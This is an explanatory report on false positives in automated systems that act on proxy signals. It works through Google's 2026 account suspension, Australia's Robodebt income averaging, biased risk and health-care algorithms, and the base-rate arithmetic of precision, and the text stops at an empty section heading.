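# False positives when automated systems act on proxy signals

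## What it means to act on a proxy

A false positive occurs when an automated system acts although the fact that would justify the action is absent. These errors arise when a system cannot observe that fact, called the target, and relies instead on something it can observe, called the proxy. A spam filter, for example, cannot observe what the recipient wants to read, so it relies on the message's wording and the sender's history. This method works because the proxy and the target usually coincide, but it produces a false positive when the proxy is present and the target is absent.

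### Google's account suspension of November 2026

On 28 November 2026 Noah Dunnagan, an engineer at the software company Railway, posted a screenshot on X of a notice that Google had disabled his account. He later described the events in an email to Business Insider, relayed in IT之家's *工程师被谷歌误封号，皮查伊承诺改进自动化账户封禁机制*. He had signed in to an idle account to activate a gift subscription to Google One. He then opened Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, which asked him to verify his identity, and Google's systems disabled the account before he had finished. He lost Gmail and Google Photos along with the coding tool, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*.

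The notice told Dunnagan that his account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot". It also said the account appeared to have been used with many others to break Google's rules, as Tabletowo's *Google zablokowało mu konto i zrobiła się afera. Zapowiedziano zmiany* reports. Dunnagan answered that he had made the account by hand some years earlier. He could appeal and download his data. Millions of people saw his post, and employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, noticed it and arranged for the account's return, according to Infobae's *Google ampliará la verificación por mensajes SMS para reducir las suspensiones* (2026). He was locked out of a secondary account for less than a day. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, points out that most people in the same position have only the appeal form.

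On 30 November, Google called the suspension a mistake and a "false positive" in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* It said its automated systems look for "anomalous signals of potential account hijacking or abuse", much as a bank watches for fraudulent access. It denied that the use of AI tools had played any part, as did its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who blamed "automated account security signals" in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026). Many developers had already concluded that AI tools did play a part, which was a natural guess because the account went down during a check that Antigravity had required. People outside the company could see what Google did and when, but not the criterion it had used.

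### Target, proxy, detector and action

The target in this case was whether a bot or a hijacker was running the account. Google cited a bot in its notice to Dunnagan, but hijacking or abuse in its public statement. The difference matters because a suspension protects the rightful owner of a hijacked account, while an account that a bot created for abuse has no such owner.

The proxy was activity that looked unusual. Google has not published the signals it counts as unusual. According to ETV Bharat, Dunnagan guessed that the signal was a long period of inactivity combined with the activation of a gift linked to a trial.

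A system that acts on a proxy uses a detector, a model or rule that estimates from the available records whether a case satisfies the proxy. Detectors usually produce a score, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold that someone chose.

The action was to suspend the entire account, though nothing about the target, the proxy or the detector required this. Google says it normally warns people who break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only the service concerned. Google's two promised remedies also affect different parts of the system. To deliver the first, fewer false positives, it would have to change the proxy, the detector or the threshold. The second, wider use of verification by text message, lets a locked-out owner get back in sooner but does not by itself reduce the number of accounts the system flags by mistake.

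Designers use a proxy because the target is hidden, slow to appear, or takes a lot of work to check. Google cannot see who is at the keyboard, and an account set up to send spam may look harmless until the spam goes out. Human investigators could settle many of these cases, but a company of Google's size could hardly have them check every unusual login.

### Two places where an error can enter

Google's help page *Your account is disabled* describes spam as unwanted content and advises users not to send content to people they don't know or to many people at once. Whether a message is unwanted depends on the person who receives it, but a machine can count the recipients. The page offers this as advice and does not describe how Google's filters work, but an engineer could build a filter on it, using "sent to more than 200 people at once" as the proxy for spam.

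Some errors occur because the detector misreads the proxy. For example, a mail server retries a failed delivery 250 times, and a filter that blocks emails with many recipients counts each attempt as a new recipient. The filter blocks the email even though the email had only one recipient. An engineer can find the miscount in the log and fix it.

The filter can also count recipients perfectly and still block the wrong message. Suppose a school writes to 400 parents to tell them that it will close because of snow. The filter blocks the message because it went to more than 200 people, even though the parents wanted it. Better counting can't fix this error, because the proxy misrepresents the target. It may even hide the problem, because a team that tests only whether the filter identifies messages sent to more than 200 people will see its results become nearly perfect while the filter keeps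 blocking the school's messages.

The gap is the set of cases in which the proxy and the target disagree. It includes target cases that the proxy misses, such as a spammer who sends unwanted messages to one stranger at a time, and non-target cases that satisfy the proxy. The important quantity for false positives is the mismatch rate, written *q*, which is the share of non-target cases that satisfy the proxy. It directly affects the rate of wrongful actions.

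Dunnagan's suspension looks like a failure of the proxy. If his reconstruction is right, the detector correctly flagged his activity as unusual, but the activity was innocent. However, the notice referred to many other accounts, so Google's systems may have linked his account to a group it had no connection with. In that case, the detector was also wrong about the facts. Google has said only that the signals were anomalous, and its logs would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

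Android Police's *When Google locks you out of your account* (2021) recalls that in 2019 Google suspended hundreds of people for the way they took part in an interactive YouTube livestream. Viewers had been warned that too much enthusiasm might trigger the company's spam bot detection. The excited viewers apparently behaved enough like bots to meet its criterion.

The other case concerns association. XDA Developers' *Google temporarily banned an app developer's personal account* reports a complaint by Raya Games, a small British company. Google closed a former colleague's account in December 2021, then the company's account, and later its main developer's personal account. The accounts shared access to a console for managing apps, so a system that looked for links would have found real ones, but those links were not necessarily evidence of wrongdoing. Google rejected the appeals, then reinstated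 every account within eight hours of a post on Reddit, so the closures were most likely a mistake. However, the story rests on the developer's own timeline, and XDA Developers noted that it left out some details.

### Counting the errors

Measuring how often a system goes wrong requires counting both the accounts it suspended and the accounts it left alone, because individual cases cannot show the rate of error. The invented figures below describe a service with one million accounts, 1,000 of which are run by bots or hijackers.

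| | Target present | Target absent | All accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System suspends | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| System does not suspend | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 4,995 accounts in the top row that have no bot or hijacker behind them are the false positives. (The 100 bots and hijackers that escape are the false negatives.) Three ratios describe the situation, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

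- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the target is present: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-target cases on which the system acts: 4,995 out of 999,000, or 0.5%.
- Precision is the share of the cases acted on in which the target is present: 900 out of 5,895, or about 15%.

A designer could truthfully report that the system catches 90% of bots and hijackers and suspends only one innocent account in 200, even though about 85 of every 100 suspensions hit the wrong person. Innocent accounts outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so 0.5% of them is more accounts than 90% of the bots and hijackers.

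Precision therefore depends on the population as well as on the detector. Suppose the same system, with the same two rates, runs on a service where a tenth of the accounts belong to bots or hijackers. It now suspends 90,000 accounts rightly and 4,500 wrongly, and its precision rises to about 95%. For the same reason, precision measured on a test set that is half bots is a poor estimate of precision on a service where bots are rare.

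Lowering the false positive rate improves precision, but the gain can disappear if the target is rarer. In *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, gave a false positive rate of 0.05% for Gmail's spam filter, where a "positive" is a message sent to the spam folder. That is a tenth of the rate used in the table. At the lower rate, the false positives in the table fall to about 500 and precision rises to 64%. If the target also becomes ten times rarer, with 100 bots or hijackers in the million accounts, the system catches 90 of them but still suspends about 500 innocent accounts, and precision falls back to 15%.

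Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, does not show any of this. The system in the table is correct on 99.5% of accounts, while a system that never suspended anybody would be correct on 99.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to the dispute over Google's suspensions. Google called false positives rare, while TechRadar thought the system was clearly catching too many. Neither gave a number, and they may have had different denominators in mind. Wrongful suspensions can be very rare among all legitimate accounts and still be common among suspended accounts, the group that includes anyone who has just received a suspension notice. Viral complaints show that errors happen, but not how many accounts Google suspended or how many of those suspensions were correct.

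### What "positive" refers to

In an automated system, a "positive" is whatever result triggers the action, so its meaning depends on the action. This differs from ordinary speech, where a positive result is good news, and from medicine, where it often means that a disease is present.

Bursztein illustrates this with account recovery, in which someone who has lost access tries to prove that the account is theirs. The system acts by letting the person in, so a false positive is a hacker it admits and a false negative is a legitimate owner it turns away. In a system that suspends accounts, the labels are reversed, and a legitimate owner who is locked out is a false positive. The same owner can therefore be a false positive of the system that suspended the account and then a false negative of the system that refused to restore it. An instruction to "minimise false positives" would protect owners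 from wrongful suspension, but in account recovery it would keep out hackers, quite possibly by turning away more owners.

The convention also covers systems that reward or accept. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output as correct. For example, a verifier might run a set of tests on a piece of code and accept the code if it passes. The target is correctness, the proxy is passing the tests, and the action is acceptance. Faulty code that passes is a false positive, like Dunnagan's suspension, because the system acted when the fact that would have justified the action was absent.

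The same table describes a verifier if "target present" is replaced with "correct answer" and "suspends" with "accepts". This verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and only 0.5% of wrong ones. If one answer in a thousand is correct, about 85% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Even a strict verifier can therefore accept mostly wrong answers when the problems are so hard that few answers are correct.

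The two errors differ in who is likely to notice them. Dunnagan knew at once that Google had made a mistake, and he had good reason to say so in public. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, nobody has an immediate reason to complain, because the result looks like a success.

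## Naming the target and finding where the proxy departs from it

A designer can find much of the gap before a system runs by writing down the target, then the proxy, then the cases where the two disagree.

### Writing down the target and the proxy

The target should be a statement that a reviewer who knew all the facts could mark true or false. "This account is abusive" is unsuitable because two reviewers could agree on every fact about the account and still disagree about whether it is abusive. "Someone other than the owner controls this account" would work, though Google would need a second statement for accounts that bots created.

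The statement of the target should also leave out the evidence. "This account shows anomalous signals" is easy to check, but it describes the proxy. A team that adopts it as the target will find no gap between target and proxy, because it has made them the same.

The description of the proxy should come from the code rather than a policy document. A policy may refer to a person's "income" while the program takes a yearly total from a database and divides it by 26. The description needs to cover which records the program reads, what period they span and how it handles missing values.

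The designer can then list who satisfies the proxy without the target, and who has the target but escapes. Here are two invented examples:

| Target | Proxy as computed | Proxy without target | Target without proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code gives the right result for every valid input | It passes 40 tests | Code that works only on the tested inputs | Correct code whose output has an extra space that the tests reject |
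| This user wants help to hurt someone | The prompt contains a word from a list | A question about how to "kill" a frozen program | A harmful request in bland words |

A designer may knowingly accept an entry in the third column, choosing a broad proxy so that fewer harmful cases get through. The list should still include that entry, because the people affected have done nothing wrong.

Developers can pass ordinary tests without naming the target or finding where the proxy departs from it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides building a predictive system into measurement, which is choosing a recorded quantity to stand for the target, and prediction, which is training a model to estimate that quantity. Developers can test the prediction on cases held out of training, but they can't test the measurement that way because the data contain only the proxy. Anyone who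 trains a model on whatever label is available has already made a measurement choice, often without noticing.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", which they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. The designer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what could still go wrong. For the spam filter, one answer would be the school's snow notice. The test takes almost no effort, but it finds only the problems that participants can think of, so it works better if they include people who deal with the cases every day.

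### A calculation that assumes away variation

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows how a proxy can go wrong even when the records are accurate. The scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments. Its target was whether a person had received more benefit than their income allowed, which depended on what they had earned each fortnight. The government compared the income people had reported with tax office data, which often gave only a total for a longer period.

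According to the blog barnoldlaw (2023), the program filled in the missing detail by dividing the amount an employer had declared evenly among the fortnights of the period under review, which was often the employment period the employer had given. If the resulting fortnightly average was more than the person could earn before their benefit fell, the program treated the difference in benefit as a debt. Some additional rules were meant to allow for people's varied circumstances, but the calculation was still based on the even division.

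Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half. The employer's record gives the whole year as the period of employment. Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. (These benefit rules are invented to keep the sums simple.)

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights, in work | Last 13 fortnights, on benefits |
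|---|---:|---:|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$125 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,525, although this person received exactly the right amount. The error comes from assuming that income was the same in every fortnight. The employer's total and the division were both correct.

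The same assumption can hide a real overpayment. Suppose another person earns A$300 a fortnight for half a year while on benefits and does not report it, then spends the other half abroad with no income and no benefits. They were overpaid A$75 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$975. But their yearly earnings of A$3,900 average A$150 a fortnight, which the rules allow, so the program finds no debt.

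Averaging assumes a steady wage, but people often claim benefits for part of a year because their income has changed, so the assumption was especially likely to be false for the people the scheme applied it to. Anybody who had kept their payslips could show what they had earned each fortnight, but the scheme looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), and few people keep payslips that long.

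Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, reported that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The amounts differ largely because the first is debt raised and the second is money collected. Other counts of victims include the 433,000 that The New Daily attributes to the politician Bill Shorten and the "more than 500,000" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. None of these is strictly a count of false positives, because a debt could be unlawful for lack of proper evidence even if the person had received too much.

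The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

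The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would make a gap like this easier to find. It called for agencies to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, to document the assumptions behind compliance measures, and to consult frontline staff while designing new programmes. A benefits officer who read that the scheme divided annual income by 26 would probably have quickly thought of seasonal workers, whose income varies through the year.

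### A record of something else

A proxy can also differ from its target because the available records describe a different event. Courts in the United States often use statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train those tools on arrests and convictions. An arrest depends on where the police were looking as well as on what the person did, so the proxy includes people who were wrongly arrested and misses offenders who were never caught.

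The difference is systematic. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle in which the concentration of police resources led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movement to measure speeding and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for the amount of speeding.

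Health care provides a better-measured case because researchers could compare the proxy with something much closer to the target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. This extra care was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost is an attractive proxy because it appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

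The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They linked the scores to insurance claims and to medical records, including diagnoses and laboratory tests. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

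The algorithm predicted cost well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. It was a much worse guide to health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference in cost to barriers such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and distrust of the health system, although they could not separate these causes with their data. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race would not have helped.

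A "positive" here is acceptance into the programme. Places are scarce, so a healthier patient with expensive care can take a place from a sicker patient with cheaper care, which produces a false positive and a false negative at once. The researchers simulated removing this error by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

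That simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not have been available in advance. A more realistic estimate comes from an experiment in which the team trained new models on the hospital's data in the same way but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at predicting cost, and its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

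Whether the original algorithm was wrong depends on the target. It accurately identified the patients who would cost the most in both groups, and the manufacturer's choice to predict cost was reasonable to consider because the programme existed partly to save money. But the stated aim was to find patients with complex needs. The number of chronic conditions is a closer proxy for need than cost is, though still a proxy. If the hospital had written down its target, it would have had to choose between these aims before anyone trained a model.

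### Records that the action changes

The programme itself can also make the hospital's records misleading. Suppose a patient with severe diabetes gets a high score, joins the programme and stays out of hospital because a nurse helps to manage the disease. In the next year's data this patient looks healthy, and the decision to enrol them looks like a false positive. If developers retrain the algorithm on those data, it may learn to score similar patients as needing no help. Before Obermeyer and colleagues could rely on their health measures, they had to check that the programme had no large effect on those measures.

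Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. It is one of five sources of error in their framework, and four of the five arise only when a decision can change the outcome or determine whether anybody observes it. (The fifth, outcome measurement error, is the mismatch between cost and need, or between arrest and offence, and can occur in any system.)

Bail decisions illustrate the other three. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends on release only if a judge lets them go, so the data lack this outcome for people in detention, a problem called selective labels. Selection bias makes it worse, because judges do not choose at random, and the defendants they release may differ from those they detain. There may also be confounding. A judge may have released someone because of a fact missing from the database, such as a relative's promise to drive them to court, and the same fact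 may have kept them out of trouble.

The remedy begins with stating the target precisely. The judge needs to know whether a person would commit a crime if released, but "this person will commit a crime" doesn't specify whether the person is released or detained. The hospital needs to know how ill the patient would become without the programme. Both targets concern what would happen under a particular decision, so estimating them requires assumptions about cause and effect as well as accurate prediction.

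### Why more data can make decisions worse

Developers commonly give a model all the information they have, assuming that more information will either improve its predictions or do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when the label is a proxy, because an extra feature may improve predictions of the proxy while worsening predictions of the target.

In an invented example, two people have two arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed district, where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other in a district where only a fifth do. The first has therefore committed about four offences, and the second about ten. If behaviour tends to drift towards the average, and they commit five and eight offences next year, the expected number of arrests is 2.5 for the first person and 1.6 for the second.

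A model given only the arrest records gives both people the same score. If it is also given their districts, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person and so ranks them higher, although the second will commit more offences. The district is evidence about offending, because two arrests suggest less offending where there are more police. But a model trained to predict arrests raises the score of someone in a heavily policed district, when a model of offending would lower it.

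The mathematics is short. Let *Y* be the target, and let *P* be the best prediction of the proxy from the existing features. Let *D* be the amount by which the prediction changes when the model also uses a new feature, *Z*. With *E* for the average over all cases, the new feature changes the squared error, measured against the target, by

E[(P + D − Y)²] − E[(P − Y)²] = E[D²] − 2E[DY].

The terms that contain both *D* and *P* cancel, because *D* averages zero among people with the same existing features. E[D²] is never negative, so the new feature can reduce the error only if the changes it causes tend to go in the same direction as the target. If they are unrelated to the target or go the opposite way, the model does better without the feature.

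This leads to a practical rule for a single feature when the prediction is linear in it. The developer should drop a new feature if, among people who are alike on all the other features, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the target, or the reverse. The same applies if it affects the prediction of the proxy but is uncorrelated with the target. By the equation, a linear feature also does harm when its slopes for the proxy and the target have the same sign but the slope for the target is less than half as steep.

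Random errors in the label do not cause this problem. If clerks mistype some of the numbers, too high as often as too low and regardless of the person concerned, their mistakes average out, and the best prediction of the label is also the best prediction of the target. E[DY] then equals E[D²], so the new feature changes the error by −E[D²], which either reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. More cases also help, because they average out more of the typing errors. When the label is arrests, more cases give a more exact estimate of arrests but do not change the gap between arrests and the target.

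Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. Adding location made the model worse if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The experiment can't settle whether a real court should leave out location, because the answer depends on how the true reoffending rates of these groups compare.

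Their second test used data released by Obermeyer's team, which included a measure of health. The data were a synthetic approximation of the originals, to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted cost, but the fuller one used 150 predictors, while the simpler one used 128 and left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size the researchers tried, the simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

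The rule is hard to apply because a developer can calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy but usually not with the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting target data for a small sample, which may be enough to choose the features even if it is too small to train a model. If that isn't possible, a developer can simulate the target under several plausible assumptions and check whether the choice of features changes. Dropping a feature also doesn't replace the proxy, so a model without location still predicts arrests.

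### Past human decisions as ground truth

When no record of the target exists, developers often train a model to imitate earlier human decisions. A university may want to identify the applicants who would do best on a course, but have only the scores that admissions officers gave in previous years. This proxy wrongly includes applicants whom the officers overrated and leaves out those they underrated. If the officers tended to favour a particular group, the model can learn to do the same.

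Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested a way to narrow this kind of gap. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and made a second, biased set by adding points for men and subtracting them for women. The average adjustment ranged from zero to 2.5 points in each direction, with some random variation. They then trained models on the biased scores and checked the results against the original scores.

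One model used text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces from a document. The researchers left gender out of the data, but the embeddings still contained information about it. Given the embeddings for one man and one woman, a separate model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, and 81.2% of the time after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues. The admissions model could therefore reproduce the bias in its training scores. With the largest adjustment, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants.

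As an alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures the staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of a recommendation. A language model rated every application on each measure, and the researchers trained a new model on those ratings. The new model learned from the same biased scores but had far less information for inferring an applicant's gender.

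When the researchers changed the signs of gender in an application, the rubric model's prediction hardly changed. At every level of bias, it also chose the most gender-balanced group of applicants and the group with the highest original scores. A model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately and the original scores less accurately, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem describes. The rubric lets developers choose features without first measuring each one's correlation with the target, by keeping only those that experts can justify.

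A skewed result does not prove that the labels were biased. When the researchers trained the embedding model on scores with no added bias, it still favoured applications that appeared to come from women by about 0.67 points. The bias disappeared when they added the rubric measures, so the embeddings had probably missed something relevant that was associated with gender. Isley and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened with an Amazon hiring tool that marked down CVs containing words such as "women's", a fault that people usually blame on biased hiring records.

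It is less certain how far the rubric would help with real bias, because the researchers created artificial bias with an adjustment that depended only on gender and chance. Removing information about gender is a good defence against that kind of bias, but real officers might instead undervalue something that women do more often, such as public service. Public service could properly be in the rubric, and a model trained on those officers' scores would give it too little weight, a risk that Isley and colleagues acknowledge. Guerdan and colleagues had already warned that researchers often design artificial errors to suit the method they are testing, which can make the method look more reliable than it is.

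Using the original scores as the truth also favoured the rubric, because staff from the programme that produced those scores had helped to write the 396 measures. The experiment shows that a rubric can recover what officers would have decided without the added bias, at one programme and in one admissions cycle, but not that the officers were right about who would do well. Testing that would require records of how applicants went on to perform, and a university has those only for the people it admitted.

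## Calculating how many false positives the gap will cause

Developers can predict how often a system will act on innocent cases if they know three rates. Two describe the detector, and developers usually have these already from testing it against the proxy. The third is the mismatch rate, *q*, which they have to estimate by checking real cases against the target.

### Splitting the wrongful actions

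A wrongful action happens either because an innocent case satisfies the proxy, as with the school's snow notice, or because the detector misread the case, as with the mail server's retries.

Let *t* be the share of cases satisfying the proxy that the detector flags, and *f* the share of all other cases that it flags. These are the detector's true and false positive rates, measured against the proxy. Now consider only the non-target cases. A share *q* of them satisfy the proxy, and the detector flags a share *t* of those, which contributes *qt* to the false positive rate. The remaining share, 1 − *q*, do not satisfy the proxy, and the detector flags a share *f* of those, which contributes (1 − *q*)*f*. Adding the two gives

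false positive rate = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f* = *f* + *q*(*t* − *f*).

If no innocent case satisfied the proxy, *q* would be zero and the false positive rate would be *f*, the figure in the developer's test results. The gap adds *q*(*t* − *f*) to that rate. A good detector has *t* close to 1 and *f* close to 0, so its false positive rate is roughly *f* + *q*.

The formula also implies that a more sensitive detector can do more harm. If *f* and *q* stay fixed, raising *t* increases the false positive rate because the detector finds more of the innocent cases that satisfy the proxy.

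The same steps give the share of target cases that the system catches, which is *f* + *c*(*t* − *f*) if the proxy covers a share *c* of them.

The derivation assumes that *t* is the same for innocent cases that satisfy the proxy as for all cases that satisfy it, and that *f* is the same for innocent cases that don't satisfy the proxy as for all cases that don't. This is correct if the detector's decision depends on the target only through the proxy. A filter that only counts recipients meets this condition, since it treats a school's message to 400 people exactly as it treats a spammer's.

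### A million accounts

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are targets, meaning a bot or a hijacker runs them. The proxy covers 900 of the targets and 4,995 (0.5%) of the other accounts. The detector flags 95% of the accounts that satisfy the proxy and 0.1% of those that don't. All of these figures are illustrative.

| Kind of account | Number | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
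| Target present, proxy satisfied | 900 | 855 |
| Target present, proxy not satisfied | 100 | 0 |
| Target absent, proxy satisfied | 4,995 | 4,745 |
| Target absent, proxy not satisfied | 994,005 | 994 |
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 6,594 |

The system acts on about 6,594 accounts. About 5,600 of them satisfy the proxy, so its precision against the proxy is about 85%. But only about 855 are targets, so its precision against the target is about 13%.

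The formula gives the same result. The false positive rate is 0.1% + 0.5% × (95% − 0.1%), or about 0.57%. Among 999,000 innocent accounts, that means about 5,739 wrongful suspensions. The developer's test against the proxy showed a false positive rate of 0.1%, less than a fifth of the true rate. About 83% of the wrongful suspensions come from the gap, and the rest from misreadings.

### Improving the detector or the proxy

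The team could try to improve this system in several ways. The table recalculates the example with one change at a time.

| Change | Accounts acted on | Targets among them | Precision against proxy | Precision against target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6,594 | 855 | 85% | 13% |
| Halve *f*, to 0.05% | 6,097 | 855 | 92% | 14% |
| Perfect detector of the proxy | 5,895 | 900 | 100% | 15% |
| Halve *q*, to 0.25% | 4,224 | 855 | 76% | 20% |

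A perfect detector of the proxy raises precision against the target by only about two percentage points. It produces the same 900 correct and 4,995 wrongful suspensions as in the report's first table. Halving *q* helps considerably more, sparing about 2,370 innocent people from suspension.

Halving *q* is the most useful change in the table, but a team that judged the system by its precision against the proxy would reject it, because that precision falls from 85% to 76%. Fewer accounts satisfy the proxy, while the number of misreadings stays almost the same, so misreadings make up a larger share of what the system flags.

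There is a simple reason why improving the detector has so little effect. The ratio of correct to wrongful actions is

(targets ÷ non-targets) × (share of targets caught ÷ false positive rate).

When the detector never misreads an account that doesn't satisfy the proxy, *f* is zero, the share caught is *ct*, and the false positive rate is *qt*. Dividing the share caught by the false positive rate cancels *t* and leaves *c* ÷ *q*. In the example, this ratio is 90% ÷ 0.5%, or 180. With 999 innocent accounts for every target, that gives 0.18 correct suspensions for each wrongful one, or a precision of 15%. No detector whose decision depends only on the proxy can do better. A detector with no such misreadings has the same precision even if it finds only half of the accounts that satisfy the proxy.

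To go beyond 15%, the team has to change *c* or *q*. Raising *c* from 90% to 100% would lift the ceiling to only about 17%, so most of the possible gain comes from *q*. The team might change *q* by requiring a second sign of abuse as well as an unusual login, as long as this doesn't exclude too many real hijackings.

### The effect of the base rate

Precision depends on the base rate because the ratio above also includes the number of targets for each non-target. If the million accounts include 10,000 targets instead of 1,000, and *c*, *q*, *t* and *f* stay the same, the system acts on about 14,239 accounts, of which 8,551 are targets. Precision rises from 13% to 60%. It reaches 50% when about one account in 150 is a target.

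With the additional targets, the false positive rate is still 0.57%. Wrongful suspensions fall only from 5,739 to 5,688, because there are slightly fewer innocent accounts. Precision improves because the system makes many more correct suspensions.

With only 100 targets, precision against the target drops to about 1.5%, while precision against the proxy only drops from 85% to 83%. Nearly all the accounts that satisfy the proxy were already innocent, so they still satisfy it when there are fewer targets. Test results against the proxy would therefore give almost no warning that a system had become useless.

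People often ignore the base rate when they judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

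He then applied the calculation to software that looks for intrusions on a computer network. He imagined a small installation that records 1,000,000 log entries a day, grouped into 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are correct. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false positive rate, 58% of alarms are still correct even if the software catches only 70% of intrusions.

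Axelsson argued that if most alarms were false, people would soon stop responding to them, even if they had time to check every one. He based this on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run such an experiment with computer security staff.

His calculation treats the false positive rate as a single number, so it applies even when the proxy is perfect. In the million-account example, setting *q* to zero raises precision only to 46%, because the detector still wrongly flags 0.1% of a very large innocent population. The gap adds more false positives, which better detection can't remove.

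Anomaly detection, one kind of software that Axelsson discusses, treats anything unusual for a user as suspect, much as Google says its account security does. It uses unusual behavior as a proxy for intrusion. To reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while flagging nearly everything unusual, such software would need *q* to be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Ordinary users would have to do almost nothing unusual, which seems unlikely. In the studies that Axelsson compared, every anomaly detector had a false positive rate at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed. Some detectors that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement. The calculation still applies, but those products are now decades old, so the comparison is a poor guide to current ones.

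Banks have a similar problem when they search for money laundering. *The Firm's Bayes Problem*, by wildetruth, cites Bank Policy Institute figures for a sample of large American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one report for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. These figures are consistent with very low precision but don't measure it, because a report that nobody pursues may still describe a crime.

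### When the score carries other information about the target

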